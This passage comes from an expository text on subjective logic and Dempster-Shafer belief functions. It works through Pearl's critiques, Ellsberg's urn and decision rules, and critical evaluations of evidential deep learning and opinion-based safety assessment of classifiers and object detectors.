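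Their rule has drawbacks too. It dilates, since Art's probability of exactly 1/3 widens to the same interval whichever name he hears. Updating on two pieces of evidence in turn can also give a different result from updating on both at once, because the bounds lose some of the information in the original set of distributions.

### Multiplying likelihoods instead

For pooling evidence, Pearl proposes a shortcut. Each mass function assigns every single answer w a likelihood, the total mass of the sets that contain it:

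λ(w) = Σ m(A), summing over the sets A that contain w

In the medical example, the temperature reading gives flu, a cold and an allergy likelihoods of 1, 1 and 0.4, and the skin test gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the two likelihoods for each condition gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If the prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the posterior probabilities are 0.521, 0.313 and 0.167. Combining the prior and both mass functions by Dempster's rule gives the same answer but takes more calculation. Pearl concludes that the extra structure of a mass function has no effect once someone supplies a full prior.

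Pearl did see one use for masses. A person who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20 per cent sure" usually wants the listener to become more confident in the claim, even if the listener already gives it a probability of 1/2. A mass of 0.2 on the claim expresses this directly and translates into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 in the claim's favour. In his rejoinder, Pearl was disappointed that none of his respondents had explained what this translation loses.

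All three complaints come from his question about why anyone should want the probability that the evidence proves A when they could have the probability of A. A technician repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, and she may replace the wrong parts if she considers only the probability that the evidence proves it faulty.

Pearl (1999), in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, a message to a mailing list, describes a school timetable for which the probability of proof is the right quantity. One teacher has an 80 per cent chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays. A colleague who hates Tuesday evenings will get out of working them if any other timetable is possible, so she wants to know the probability that none is, which is what belief measures. But Dempster's rule assumes that the evidence is consistent, and a school may find that no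 timetable satisfies everyone. Pearl had noticed the same difficulty in 1990 with construction schedules, where discarding the conflict would discard the possibility that the project can't go ahead as planned.

### Shafer's reply and the thousand guards

Besides arguing that people can't always construct a convincing probability of A, Shafer rejected the sandwich principle as a general rule of reasoning in his 1992 response. He argued that the principle is persuasive when a probability model specifies in advance that a person will learn either B or not-B. Outside such a model, he thought, what the person would have believed had she learned the opposite matters much less. He added that sets of probabilities also violate the principle.

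In discussing the prisoners, Shafer distinguishes two ways evidence can bear on a question. He calls a connection transitory if it holds on only one occasion, like the one between Betty's reliability and a fallen tree. The random choice of a prisoner determines the answer every time, so its connection to the question is permanent. Dempster's rule requires that the two pieces of evidence not interact in a systematically misleading way. The guard violates this condition by always choosing a statement that leaves Art among the suspects, so Shafer concludes that the rule doesn't apply.

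Pearl asked for a precise test of permanence that would exclude the prisoners example without also excluding most practical uses. If the three chances of 1/3 came from three equally strong clues, one against each man, instead of from a random choice, the connection would seem transitory, and Dempster's rule would again give 1/2. Pearl's argument is stronger because the trouble comes from how the guard chooses a name, which is the same wherever the original chances came from.

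He also imagined Art asking 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and all of them naming Carl. This would be an extraordinary coincidence unless Bob was the condemned man and the guards could not name him. If each guard chooses at random when he has a choice, ten guards reduce Art's probability of being the condemned man to 1/1,025. If the guards instead share an unknown preference for one name, and Art gives that preference a flat distribution, his probability after n guards is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 after 1,000. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 however many guards he asks.

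Sets of probabilities violate the sandwich principle, as Shafer said, but Pearl pointed out that they satisfy a weaker version: the original interval can't lie wholly above or below the range covered by the intervals after B and after not-B. Fagin and Halpern's interval for Art meets this condition, since 1/3 lies between 0 and 1/2, but Dempster's result does not.

Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) defend the theory on different grounds in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, interpreting belief functions within ordinary probability theory as intervals of possible values. Pearl objects to this interpretation because the interval for Art shrinks to a point even though nobody has learned how the guard chooses.

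Pearl wants a degree of belief to have a meaning that doesn't depend on the process that produced it. Provan (1992), in *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts that belief functions fail some of Pearl's tests by that standard, but doubts that the standard is always necessary or desirable. Subjective logic also has to relax this standard, because the rule for combining masses depends on their source. The masses (0.9, 0, 0.1) should be combined by cumulative fusion if they come from eighteen trials, and by Dempster's rule if they come from Betty. Someone who receives only the masses can't tell which rule to use, so letting meaning depend on the process works only if people also pass on a description of the process.

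In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) trace the dispute to two uses of the same mathematics. A belief function can be treated as a generalised probability or as a representation of evidence. A person can update a generalised probability, while Dempster's rule is for combining representations of evidence. Art's chances of 1/3 are probabilities, and he wants to update them.

### How much the two calculi can express

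Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *A Comparison of Bayesian and Belief Function Reasoning*, argue that the two calculi have "roughly the same expressive power" despite their different meanings and rules. An analyst can build a model in whichever suits the problem and then transform it into the other. Cobb and Shenoy later examined ways to turn a belief-function model into an equivalent probability model.

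This doesn't settle Pearl's complaint about representation. He compares belief functions with sets of probabilities, and a single distribution can't express "each event has a probability of at most 1/2" either. The transformations can also lose information if the frame stays the same. Ada's masses and Ben's both become a probability of 1/2 for heads, whether one splits the uncommitted mass equally or rescales the plausibilities. The finding is more useful as practical advice, since it bases the choice of calculus on what information an analyst can supply rather than on what each calculus can express. Verbert, Babuska and De Schutter (2017), in *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis*, observe that no framework fits a realistic diagnosis problem neatly, because only part of the available knowledge comes in the form that each one requires.

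### One proposition and several

Pearl's representation problem does not arise when there are only two possible answers. Any interval from l to h within [0, 1] corresponds to the masses b = l, d = 1 − h and u = h − l, which are never negative and always sum to 1. Someone who knows only that an event has a probability of at most 1/2 can hold the opinion (0, 0.5, 0.5, a).

The problem returns when she needs opinions about several related propositions. Suppose she holds that opinion about each of the three rival events, with a base rate of 1/3. Each event then has a projected probability of 0.167, so the three sum to 1/2, although one of them is certain to happen. Base rates of 2/3 would bring the sum to 1, but the base rates would then add up to 2. A multinomial opinion keeps the probabilities consistent, but if it gives no belief to any single event, its uncertainty mass has to be 1, which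 raises each event's upper limit from 1/2 to 1. A hyper opinion can assign mass to pairs of events, but this makes it an ordinary mass function, and Pearl's arithmetic shows that no mass function can give all three events a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1/2.

A worse problem arises when the relationship between two events is unknown. Suppose the opinion about each event is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The AND operator then gives "both happen" a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.75 and no uncertainty, although the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2. A belief function can't describe this state of knowledge exactly, but the AND operator produces an exact number without showing that it depends on assuming independence.

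Subjective logic handles rules better because it accepts conditional opinions directly. Let the opinion about B be (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.5) if A is true and (0.7, 0, 0.3, 0.5) if A is false. With a vacuous opinion about A and a base rate of 1/2, deduction gives (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.5). The belief of 0.8 lies between 0.7 and 0.9, as one would expect. Deduction cannot give a belief below the smaller of the two conditional beliefs, because it averages three opinions whose beliefs are all at least that large. However, it requires a base rate for A, which Pearl's expert didn't have.

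### Counting trials and hearing statements

Cumulative fusion avoids the sure loss, because adding a trial to the counts is ordinary Bayesian updating. Take seven successes and one failure, with a projected probability of 0.8. Another success would raise it to 0.818 and a failure would lower it to 0.727. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 0.8:

0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.727 = 0.8

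Belief would also move in opposite directions, rising from 0.7 to 0.727 after a success and falling to 0.636 after a failure. Only the uncertainty mass falls in both cases, from 0.2 to 0.182. This is harmless, because anyone about to watch another trial already knows she will soon have more evidence, though not which outcome it will favor.

Cumulative fusion doesn't solve Art's problem, because the guard's statement isn't a trial. If Art starts with a vacuous opinion about the three prisoners, with base rates of 1/3, and enters the statement as a mass of 1 on {Art, Bob}, fusing the two leaves only that mass. Dividing it in proportion to the base rates gives Art a projected probability of 1/2, and he would get the same result if the guard named Bob.

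A binomial opinion instead leaves Art's probability at 1/3, because the set {Art, Bob} overlaps both answers to "Is Art condemned?" and the guard's statement therefore becomes a vacuous opinion. This is correct if the guard picks at random between the names available to him, but the opinion would also give 1/3 if Art had chosen Carl himself and asked, "Is Carl condemned?" In that case an honest "no" should raise Art's probability to 1/2, because the guard had no choice about whom to discuss.

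| How Art learns that Carl will go free | Bayes' rule | Opinion about three prisoners | Opinion about Art only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard picks a name at random when he can | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Art asks about Carl | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Neither kind of opinion distinguishes the two situations, because both represent what the guard's words imply but not how he came to say them. Abduction can account for this, but Art needs an opinion about whether the guard would name Carl in each case: certainly yes if Bob is condemned, certainly no if Carl is, and a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 1/2 if Art is. Bayes' rule then gives a projected probability of 1/3 that Art is condemned. This works because Art has modelled the guard's choice, as Pearl said he should.

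Paul's bet on the sandwich shows that the method of calculation also matters. If he multiplies the masses for the coin and the sandwich, his opinion about winning is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). If he uses deduction, with an even chance of winning for either sandwich, it is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Both have a projected probability of 1/2, so Pearl's objection doesn't affect that number, but it does affect the uncertainty mass, which is 1 with multiplication and 0 with deduction, although Paul knows the same things in both cases.

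Cumulative fusion already pools evidence as Pearl recommends, because adding counts amounts to multiplying the likelihoods of each success rate. The information lost by translating masses into likelihoods depends on the question. If Ada's and Ben's masses each become a single likelihood ratio for heads, both ratios are 1 and the difference in their evidence is lost. For a detective deciding whether Oswald was guilty, only the ratio matters, provided that the clues are independent.

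An opinion and Pearl's likelihoods can give very different probabilities for Betty's report. Pearl's method converts her mass of 0.9 on a fallen tree into a likelihood ratio of 10. With a prior probability of 0.01, Bayes' rule gives 0.092, while the opinion's projected probability is 0.901. Pearl's figure is correct if Betty, when unreliable, always reports a fallen tree, whereas the opinion's figure requires that she then report one only as often as trees fall.

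## Choosing between bets with known and unknown odds

Two opinions can have the same projected probability but different amounts of uncertainty. Someone who has to bet on one of the two propositions may care about the difference, even if she will never see another trial. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described the best-known case in 1961.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player will draw one ball at random. She first chooses between bets I and II, then between III and IV.

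| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet II | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Bet III | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Bet IV | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose I and IV, but no assignment of probabilities to the three colours fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring IV to III implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

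and therefore that black is more probable than red. A smaller group chooses II and III, which reverses both inequalities and is just as hard to fit.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, but he considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". Economists call the common preference for known over unknown odds "ambiguity aversion".

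### Jøsang's ordering rule

In 2001, Jøsang used the urn to support a rule for ranking opinions. Given what the player knows, red has a mass of 1/3 and the set {black, yellow} has a mass of 2/3, which gives four opinions.

| Winning colours | Opinion (b, d, u, a) | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| Black | (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1/2) | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | (1/3, 0, 2/3, 1/2) | 2/3 |
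| Black or yellow | (2/3, 1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 |

The rule ranks opinions by projected probability and breaks ties in favour of lower uncertainty. Red therefore ranks above black, and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", which matches most people's choices. If the uncertainty is also equal, the opinion with the lower base rate ranks higher. Jøsang called this last criterion "more an intuitive guess". It favours the higher belief, since b = P − a·u.

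The result depends on the constructed base rates of 2001, which gave black a base rate of 1/2 because it was one of two colours sharing a mass. If the player instead gives each colour a prior of 1/3, in line with the later meaning of the base rate, the projected probability of black falls to 2/9 and that of "red or yellow" rises to 1/3 + (2/3) × (2/3) = 7/9. A player following the rule then chooses bet III over bet IV, unlike most people, without comparing the bets' uncertainties.

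Jøsang (2016), in *Decision Making Under Vagueness and Uncertainty*, avoids this problem by using one opinion about all three colours. The mass on {black, yellow} now counts as vagueness, so the opinion has no uncertainty mass, and lower uncertainty can no longer explain the choices. He instead breaks ties by "sharpness", which for these bets is the belief that the bet will win. Red (1/3) is still recommended over black (0), and "black or yellow" (2/3) over "red or yellow" (1/3).

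The two tie-breakers can favour different bets, though. In another of Jøsang's examples, urn X holds 70 red balls, 10 black ones and 20 that could be either, and drawing black wins $1,000. Urn Y holds 40 red, 20 black and 40 that could be either, and drawing black wins $500. If the unknown balls are split equally between red and black, both bets are worth $200 on average. Sharpness favours Y, where the belief in black is 0.2 rather than 0.1. Lower uncertainty would favour X, where u is 0.2 rather than 0.4. Neither reason is compelling, because the average payout could be anything from $100 to $300 for either urn.

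### Giving up a ball for known odds

If one red ball in Ellsberg's urn is replaced with a ball that is either black or yellow, the projected probability of red drops to 29/90, or 0.322, and that of black rises to 61/180, or 0.339. Black is now better on the first criterion, so the rule selects it regardless of uncertainty. A person who dislikes unknown odds may still prefer red, because it lowers her projected chance of winning by less than two percentage points and avoids a bet whose actual chance could be anything from 0 to 0.678.

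Under the 2016 version, adding one cent to the prize for black in the original urn would have the same effect. The rule thus favors known odds only to break exact ties in expected utility. Such ties are rare outside textbook examples, so the rule will nearly always recommend the same choice as expected utility with the unknown balls split equally.

*How much ambiguity aversion* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) tested how much people will give up to get known odds by varying the share of red to find where they switched between the bets in each pair. Someone who splits the unknown part equally should switch at 1/3 in both pairs. About a third of the observations fell in the area around that point, compared with a sixteenth expected from random answers. The best-fitting model included only a modest bias towards known odds.

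This fits Jøsang's rule better than Ellsberg's original choices might suggest, because the rule also switches at 1/3. But the experiment can't show whether people would give up a single ball, since its questions went straight from a red share of 1/3 to 2/7, a difference of more than four balls in ninety.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed a more flexible experiment. Subjects divided money among three assets, only one of which could pay out. One had a known 1/3 chance, and the other two split the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Because prices varied, subjects often had to give up some expected return to avoid the unknown odds. On average, the 154 subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity. A model that gives special weight to the best and worst cases was the better fit for 43 per cent of subjects, and a model that uses equal probabilities was the better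 fit for 45 per cent. A person who used uncertainty only to break ties would almost always appear to belong to the second group.

### More black balls than the urn can hold

The two readings of an opinion also differ for the urn. On the mass reading, the opinion about black, (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1/2), has a belief interval from 0 to 2/3. This is exactly right, because the urn may contain anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls.

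To get the Beta reading with W = 2, we convert the masses into counts. This gives r = 0 and s = 2 × (1/3)/(2/3) = 1, so the distribution is Beta(1, 2), with density 2(1 − p). Its mean is 1/3, as it should be, but the probability that the proportion of black balls exceeds 2/3 is

(1 − 2/3)² = 1/9

The Beta distribution thus gives a probability of one in nine to something the player knows is impossible.

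The error grows if she updates the opinion with new evidence. Suppose she draws four balls, replacing each one before the next draw, and all four are black. Adding four successes gives Beta(5, 2), which raises the projected probability of black to 5/7, or 0.714, although the urn's composition limits it to 2/3. Her disbelief in black falls from 1/3 to 1/7, even though the urn still contains all 30 red balls. If she had started by treating every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely, Bayes' rule would have given a probability of 0.56.

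The conversion to counts causes this error because it treats the disbelief of 1/3 as one past observation against black, when it represents 30 balls that no number of draws can remove. The three-colour opinion of 2016 has the opposite fault, because it has no uncertainty mass. Cumulative fusion would leave it unchanged however many black balls she drew, so she would learn nothing about the mixture of black and yellow.

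### The sure-thing principle

A Bayesian can accept that people make Ellsberg's choices and still call those choices a mistake. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a choice between two acts should not depend on cases where both have the same result. Bets I and II both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100. If we ignore yellow, III is the same bet as I, and IV is the same as II. Anyone who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV.

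Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, attacked the common choices in 1961 by combining the two pairs. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the player's first or second choice counts, and let B be the unknown proportion of black balls. Her chances of winning are then

I and IV: ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1/2

II and III: ½ × B + ½ × (1 − B) = 1/2

The unknown proportion cancels, so choosing I and IV gains her nothing. Binmore and colleagues considered whether their subjects had avoided ambiguity with a similar trick, but doubted that many would have worked it out. The argument is strong against someone who knows she faces both pairs and a coin toss, but weaker against someone who gets only one bet and so has nothing to combine it with.

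Defenders of the common choices reply that the prize for yellow does matter. Adding it to a bet on black turns unknown odds into a chance of exactly 2/3, while adding it to a bet on red makes known odds unknown. The sure-thing principle misses this effect because it compares the bets one colour at a time. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) takes this side, endorsing Ellsberg's view that even a fully rational person ought not to maximise subjective expected utility in such cases. Savage himself made the choices that break his axioms, and he stood by those choices when Ellsberg last asked him.

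Some of these choices may be consistent with Bayesian theory. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a forum post, points out that ambiguity aversion can be Bayesian if the bets are correlated with the contents of the urn. A player might suspect the organisers of leaving out black balls when they offer a prize for black, and yellow balls when they offer one for "red or yellow". She would then assign the colours different probabilities in the two pairs of bets, and choosing I and IV would maximise her expected utility. Binmore and colleagues prepared and shuffled their cards in front of the subjects to prevent such suspicions, which may be one reason they found so little ambiguity aversion.

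### Theories with a price for ambiguity

Several theories weaken the sure-thing principle. One replaces probabilities with a Choquet capacity, which assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. An event's number is never lower than that of any event it contains, but the numbers for separate events need not add up to the number for their union. A belief function is one example. In Ellsberg's urn, it assigns 0 to black and 0 to yellow, but 2/3 to black or yellow. Choquet expected utility ranks bets that pay either a fixed prize or nothing by the capacity of the winning event. The values for bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which explains why people commonly choose I over II and IV over III.

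Using a set of probabilities gives the same numbers. The player considers every proportion of black balls from 0 to 2/3 and ranks the bets by their lowest chance of winning. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives the general rule, which is to average the worst outcomes in each set that has mass, using the masses as weights.

This rule is extremely cautious. With one red ball and 89 unknown ones, the player would still bet on red, because there might be no black balls. A less cautious rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the lowest and highest expected values with weights α and 1 − α, where α measures pessimism. The table applies these rules to the urn with 29 red balls.

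| Winning colours | Projected probability | Lowest chance | Hurwicz rule, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Black | 0.339 | 0 | 0.271 |
| Red or yellow | 0.661 | 0.322 | 0.593 |
| Black or yellow | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

In the last two columns, the preferred bets are red and "black or yellow", so the common pattern still holds after a red ball is removed. With α = 0.6, the player would switch to black only when fewer than 26 red balls were left.

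Turning the masses into probabilities before choosing removes this effect. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) notes that the pignistic transformation doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices, since it gives each colour a probability of 1/3. Rescaling the plausibilities does worse, because it gives red 1/5 and black 2/5 although the player knows that a third of the balls are red.

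Ambiguity aversion is also possible on the Beta reading. Dembo and colleagues describe "smooth" models, which can penalise the spread of a second-order distribution instead of concentrating on the worst case. Suppose the player values each possible chance of winning at its square root, then averages these values. Red scores √(1/3) = 0.577, while black, with Beta(1, 2), scores 0.533. "Black or yellow" also beats "red or yellow", by 0.816 to 0.8. This calculation still includes impossible mixtures of balls, but it produces ambiguity aversion without the mass reading.

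Jøsang acknowledged in 2001 that Choquet capacities also explain the common choices. The urn example is therefore a reason to use more than a single probability, but not a reason to prefer subjective logic to the alternatives.

### Using the rest of the opinion

An opinion nevertheless contains most of what such a rule needs. Ellsberg proposed a simple one of his own, in which the player averages her best estimate of a bet's value with its lowest possible value. The weight ρ on the estimate measures her confidence in it. If the estimate is the projected probability P and the lowest value is the belief b, the result for a prize of 1 is

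ρ·P + (1 − ρ)·b = b + ρ·a·u

With ρ = 1 this is the projected probability, and with ρ = 0 it is the belief. Any value of ρ below 1 gives the common choices in the original urn. With 29 red balls, the player still prefers red if ρ is below about 0.95. Unlike Jøsang's ordering, this rule can rank a bet with known odds above one with a slightly higher projected probability. But the player has to supply ρ, because it describes her attitude as well as her evidence.

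The uncertainty mass also does not always show whether the odds are known. Suppose exactly half of a population carries a gene, and a doctor has not tested a patient picked at random. Her opinion that he carries it is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), while her opinion that a fair coin will land heads is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). She knows the odds equally well in both cases, yet Jøsang's rule ranks the coin higher, and Ellsberg's formula values a bet on the patient at only ρ/2. Both would give the same results if she had only guessed the base rate.

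## How opinions perform in machine learning and safety assessment

A rule for choosing between bets with unknown odds is only as good as the uncertainty mass it uses. In machine learning, that mass often comes from a neural network instead of a count or a witness.

### Evidence from a neural network

The last step of a neural network that classifies images into K classes normally turns the network's outputs into K probabilities that sum to 1. If an image classifier for handwritten digits is given a picture of a shoe, it still divides a probability of 1 among the ten digits, and one digit may get nearly all of it.

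Murat Şensoy, who had worked with Kaplan on deduction, proposed an alternative with colleagues in 2018, called evidential deep learning. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) describes their classifier as based on subjective logic. It outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, give the usual formulas:

S = Σ eₖ + K

bₖ = eₖ / S

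u = K / S

The projected probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S. These are the Dirichlet formulas with equal base rates and a prior weight of K. For three classes with evidence of 7, 1 and 0, S is 11, the beliefs are 0.636, 0.091 and 0, and u is 0.273.

Eight observations would give the same numbers, but here nobody has counted any. The network learned to map images to evidence by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, so whether u reflects a lack of data depends on the loss.

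### What the loss rewards

The 2018 loss has two parts. The first is the expected squared error of probabilities drawn from the network's distribution. With two classes, let the correct label y be 1 or 0, and let p come from a Beta distribution with mean P and variance v. Then

expected value of (p − y)² = (P − y)² + v

The variance can only increase this error, so the first part favours a narrow distribution even if the training set is tiny. The second part penalises departures from a flat distribution and is multiplied by a constant λ that the programmer chooses.

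Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where the two parts balance. For several related losses, which use the logarithm of the correct class's probability instead of squared error, the ideal Dirichlet parameters are

αₖ = 1 + ηₖ / λ

Here ηₖ is the true probability of class k for that input. Counting n observations would give about 1 + n·ηₖ. The network's total evidence is therefore 1/λ for every input it has learned about, however much training data there was. The 2018 loss has no such simple formula, but its target doesn't depend on the amount of data either.

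This is because the penalty applies to every training example. If the same input appears n times, the loss includes n labels and n penalties, so their balance doesn't change as n grows. In Bayes' rule, the prior enters only once. The table compares the two for a two-class question and an ideal network.

| Examples of the same input | u from counting | u learned with λ = 0.1 | u learned with λ = 0.01 |
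|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.020 |
| 98 | 0.020 | 0.167 | 0.020 |
| 9,998 | 0.0002 | 0.167 | 0.020 |

Real networks behaved much like this. When Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose but the measured ignorance stayed almost constant. The uncertainty attributed to chance in the data also varied with λ, although λ is set by the programmer and has no effect on that chance.

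In 2022, Viktor Bengs and colleagues argued that ignorance should fall as data accumulates and vanish in the limit, and that evidential losses don't ensure this. Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs, which took the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0 instead of minus infinity. But Shen and colleagues' own analysis still supports the criticism of evidential losses.

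### Comparing the uncertainty with a reference

A constant u is clearly wrong, but the right value is harder to determine. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed a reference for comparison. They created an artificial two-class problem with known true probabilities, drew 100 training sets of the same size, and trained an ordinary network on each. The spread of the 100 predictions shows how much a prediction depends on the particular training data.

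They then compared this spread with the Beta distributions of evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, the learned distributions were far too narrow, and their parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs unlike any in the training data. Varying λ between 0 and 0.5 made little difference.

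Some evidential methods use a loss that depends only on the mean of the distribution. Beta(2, 1) and Beta(200, 100) both have a mean of 2/3, so they have the same loss, even though their uncertainties u are 0.667 and 0.007. In 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples, Jürgens and colleagues got widely varying parameters with this loss. Adding a penalty reduced the variation.

The reference depends on the type of network and how it learns, and is not presented as the true uncertainty. A posterior distribution, which a Bayesian might prefer as the reference, would also narrow as relevant data came in, so an uncertainty mass fixed by λ would not track it either.

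The value of u can still be useful for ranking inputs. A classifier can pick out unfamiliar images as long as it gives them less evidence than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues think this explains why evidential methods often do well at that task. Shen and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a standard set of photographs and found that detection of unfamiliar images was generally better with smaller values. With ten classes, λ = 0.0001 pushes u for familiar images towards 0.001, the value that 10,000 observations of each image would give.

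As a remedy, Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one more network to reproduce the spread of their predictions as a Dirichlet distribution. The uncertainty then falls as the data grows, and the method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and likely mistakes. It takes more computation, so it loses part of the appeal of using a single network. The output can still be written as an opinion, so the problem came from how the network learned its evidence rather than from the format.

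### Fusing learned evidence

Work on learned evidence has continued. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites all three critiques. Some recent systems combine several learned opinions, which raises the old problem of overlapping evidence.

The classifier by Ruan and colleagues looks for signs of mental health problems in text. One language model represents the text's general meaning, and another analyses its symptoms, emotions and patterns of thought. Each of these four views produces an opinion, and Dempster's rule combines the four opinions. The classifier's accuracy on three datasets was 0.835, 0.731 and 0.751. Ruan and colleagues report that its uncertainty matched errors better than that of competing methods.

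Dempster's rule assumes that the views are independent, but all four come from the same text and three come from the same language model. Suppose that, on a question with two answers, each view assigns a mass of 0.8 to one answer, 0 to the other and 0.2 to uncertainty, which is equivalent to eight observations. The combined uncertainty mass is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, equivalent to 1,248 observations. If a misreading of one sentence affects all four views, the classifier will be almost certain of the wrong answer.

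Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, use cumulative fusion to classify items in a network, such as products that people buy together. Their system adds up evidence from an item's close neighbours and from progressively wider neighbourhoods. Because the wider neighbourhoods include the closer ones, it counts the same neighbours more than once. Accuracy may still improve, but the total doesn't measure how much separate evidence there is.

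### Trust inside a network

*PaTAS* attaches opinions to a network's inputs and internal weights as well as its predictions. At each neuron, it discounts the opinion about each input by the opinion about the corresponding weight, then averages the results. The opinion about a weight comes from training, where small corrections count as evidence for the weight and large corrections as evidence against it.

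One experiment compared how well different methods detect unfamiliar or corrupted images. One of them was Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates Bayesian reasoning by repeating a prediction, in this case 30 times, with random neurons switched off. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar or corrupted image as less trustworthy than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

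| Method | Clothing shown to a digit classifier | Digits shown to a clothing classifier | Corrupted digits | Corrupted clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust framework | 0.975 | 0.781 | 0.972 | 0.835 |
| Its input scores alone | 1.000 | 0.481 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 0.834 | 0.621 | 0.545 |
| Ordinary class probabilities | 0.883 | 0.805 | 0.631 | 0.558 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.883 | 0.767 | 0.547 | 0.510 |

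The approximate Bayesian method beat the evidential classifier on every task, and the evidential classifier never did better than ordinary class probabilities. The comparison used small networks and one set of training choices, but it gives no evidence that learned opinions are better than the alternatives.

The trust framework did much better on three of the four tasks. Its advantage came from scores that measure how closely an image's pixels match the training data, not from subjective logic's discounting and averaging. When full trust in every input replaced these scores, the result fell from 0.975 to 0.896 for clothing shown to a digit classifier and from 0.972 to 0.639 for corrupted digits.

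The opinions about weights have a different use, which is to warn of problems that accuracy may not reveal. In another experiment, the researchers added a patch to a third of the training images and swapped the labels of the 6s and 9s among them. The trained network recognised unpatched 3s and 6s about equally well, with accuracies of 98.0 and 97.6 per cent, but its trust was 0.884 for the 3s and only 0.503 for the 6s. However, the researchers had marked the altered labels as distrusted beforehand.

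In a further test, the trust value showed that some labels were wrong but not how many. Randomly changing 10 per cent of the labels lowered it from 0.998 to 0.682, and changing 50 per cent lowered it only to 0.681. Counting the labels that contradicted the network's confident predictions gave 9.9 and 46.1 per cent, which is much more informative but requires access to the training data. The test had no Bayesian baseline.

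### Detection rates in different weather

Opinions are better supported when engineers can count successes and failures. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) evaluates an object detector for driving by treating each person in the test images as a trial.

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | u | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
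| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The pooled figure hides a very poor result in fog. The value of u correctly reflects how little data that result rests on, but it may even understate the shortage of data, because several of the 22 people could have appeared in the same image.

The only baseline was a single pooled detection rate. A Bayesian analysis that separated the conditions and started from a flat prior would give Beta(6, 18) for fog, with the same mean of 0.25. The improvement therefore comes from separating the conditions, which ordinary statistics can do equally well. Herd and colleagues write that their contribution is "not a novel theory" but the way they build these estimates into safety contracts.

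They also use deduction to combine the conditions into one overall opinion. Its projected probability is the same as the pooled one, 0.653, but its uncertainty mass is about 21 times as large. They attribute the increase to sparse data in some conditions and uncertainty about how often each condition occurs.

A direct Bayesian calculation doesn't support this explanation. The calculation uses a Dirichlet distribution over every combination of condition and result, such as "fog, detected" and "fog, missed". Summing the detection parameters and the miss parameters separately gives nearly the same Beta distribution as pooling, even though the model includes both sources of uncertainty. The extra uncertainty seems to come from deduction itself, which Kaplan and colleagues had already found to overstate uncertainty. An engineer might still want more uncertainty because real roads may be foggier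 than the test set, but the factor of 21 doesn't measure that risk.

Sometimes the conditions themselves are uncertain. Suppose the probability is 0.8 that the day is clear and 0.2 that it is foggy, and the detector misses a person. The method adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-day record and 0.2 to the fog record. But a miss is itself a sign of fog. With miss rates of 0.35 on clear days and 0.75 in fog, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fog to

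0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.35

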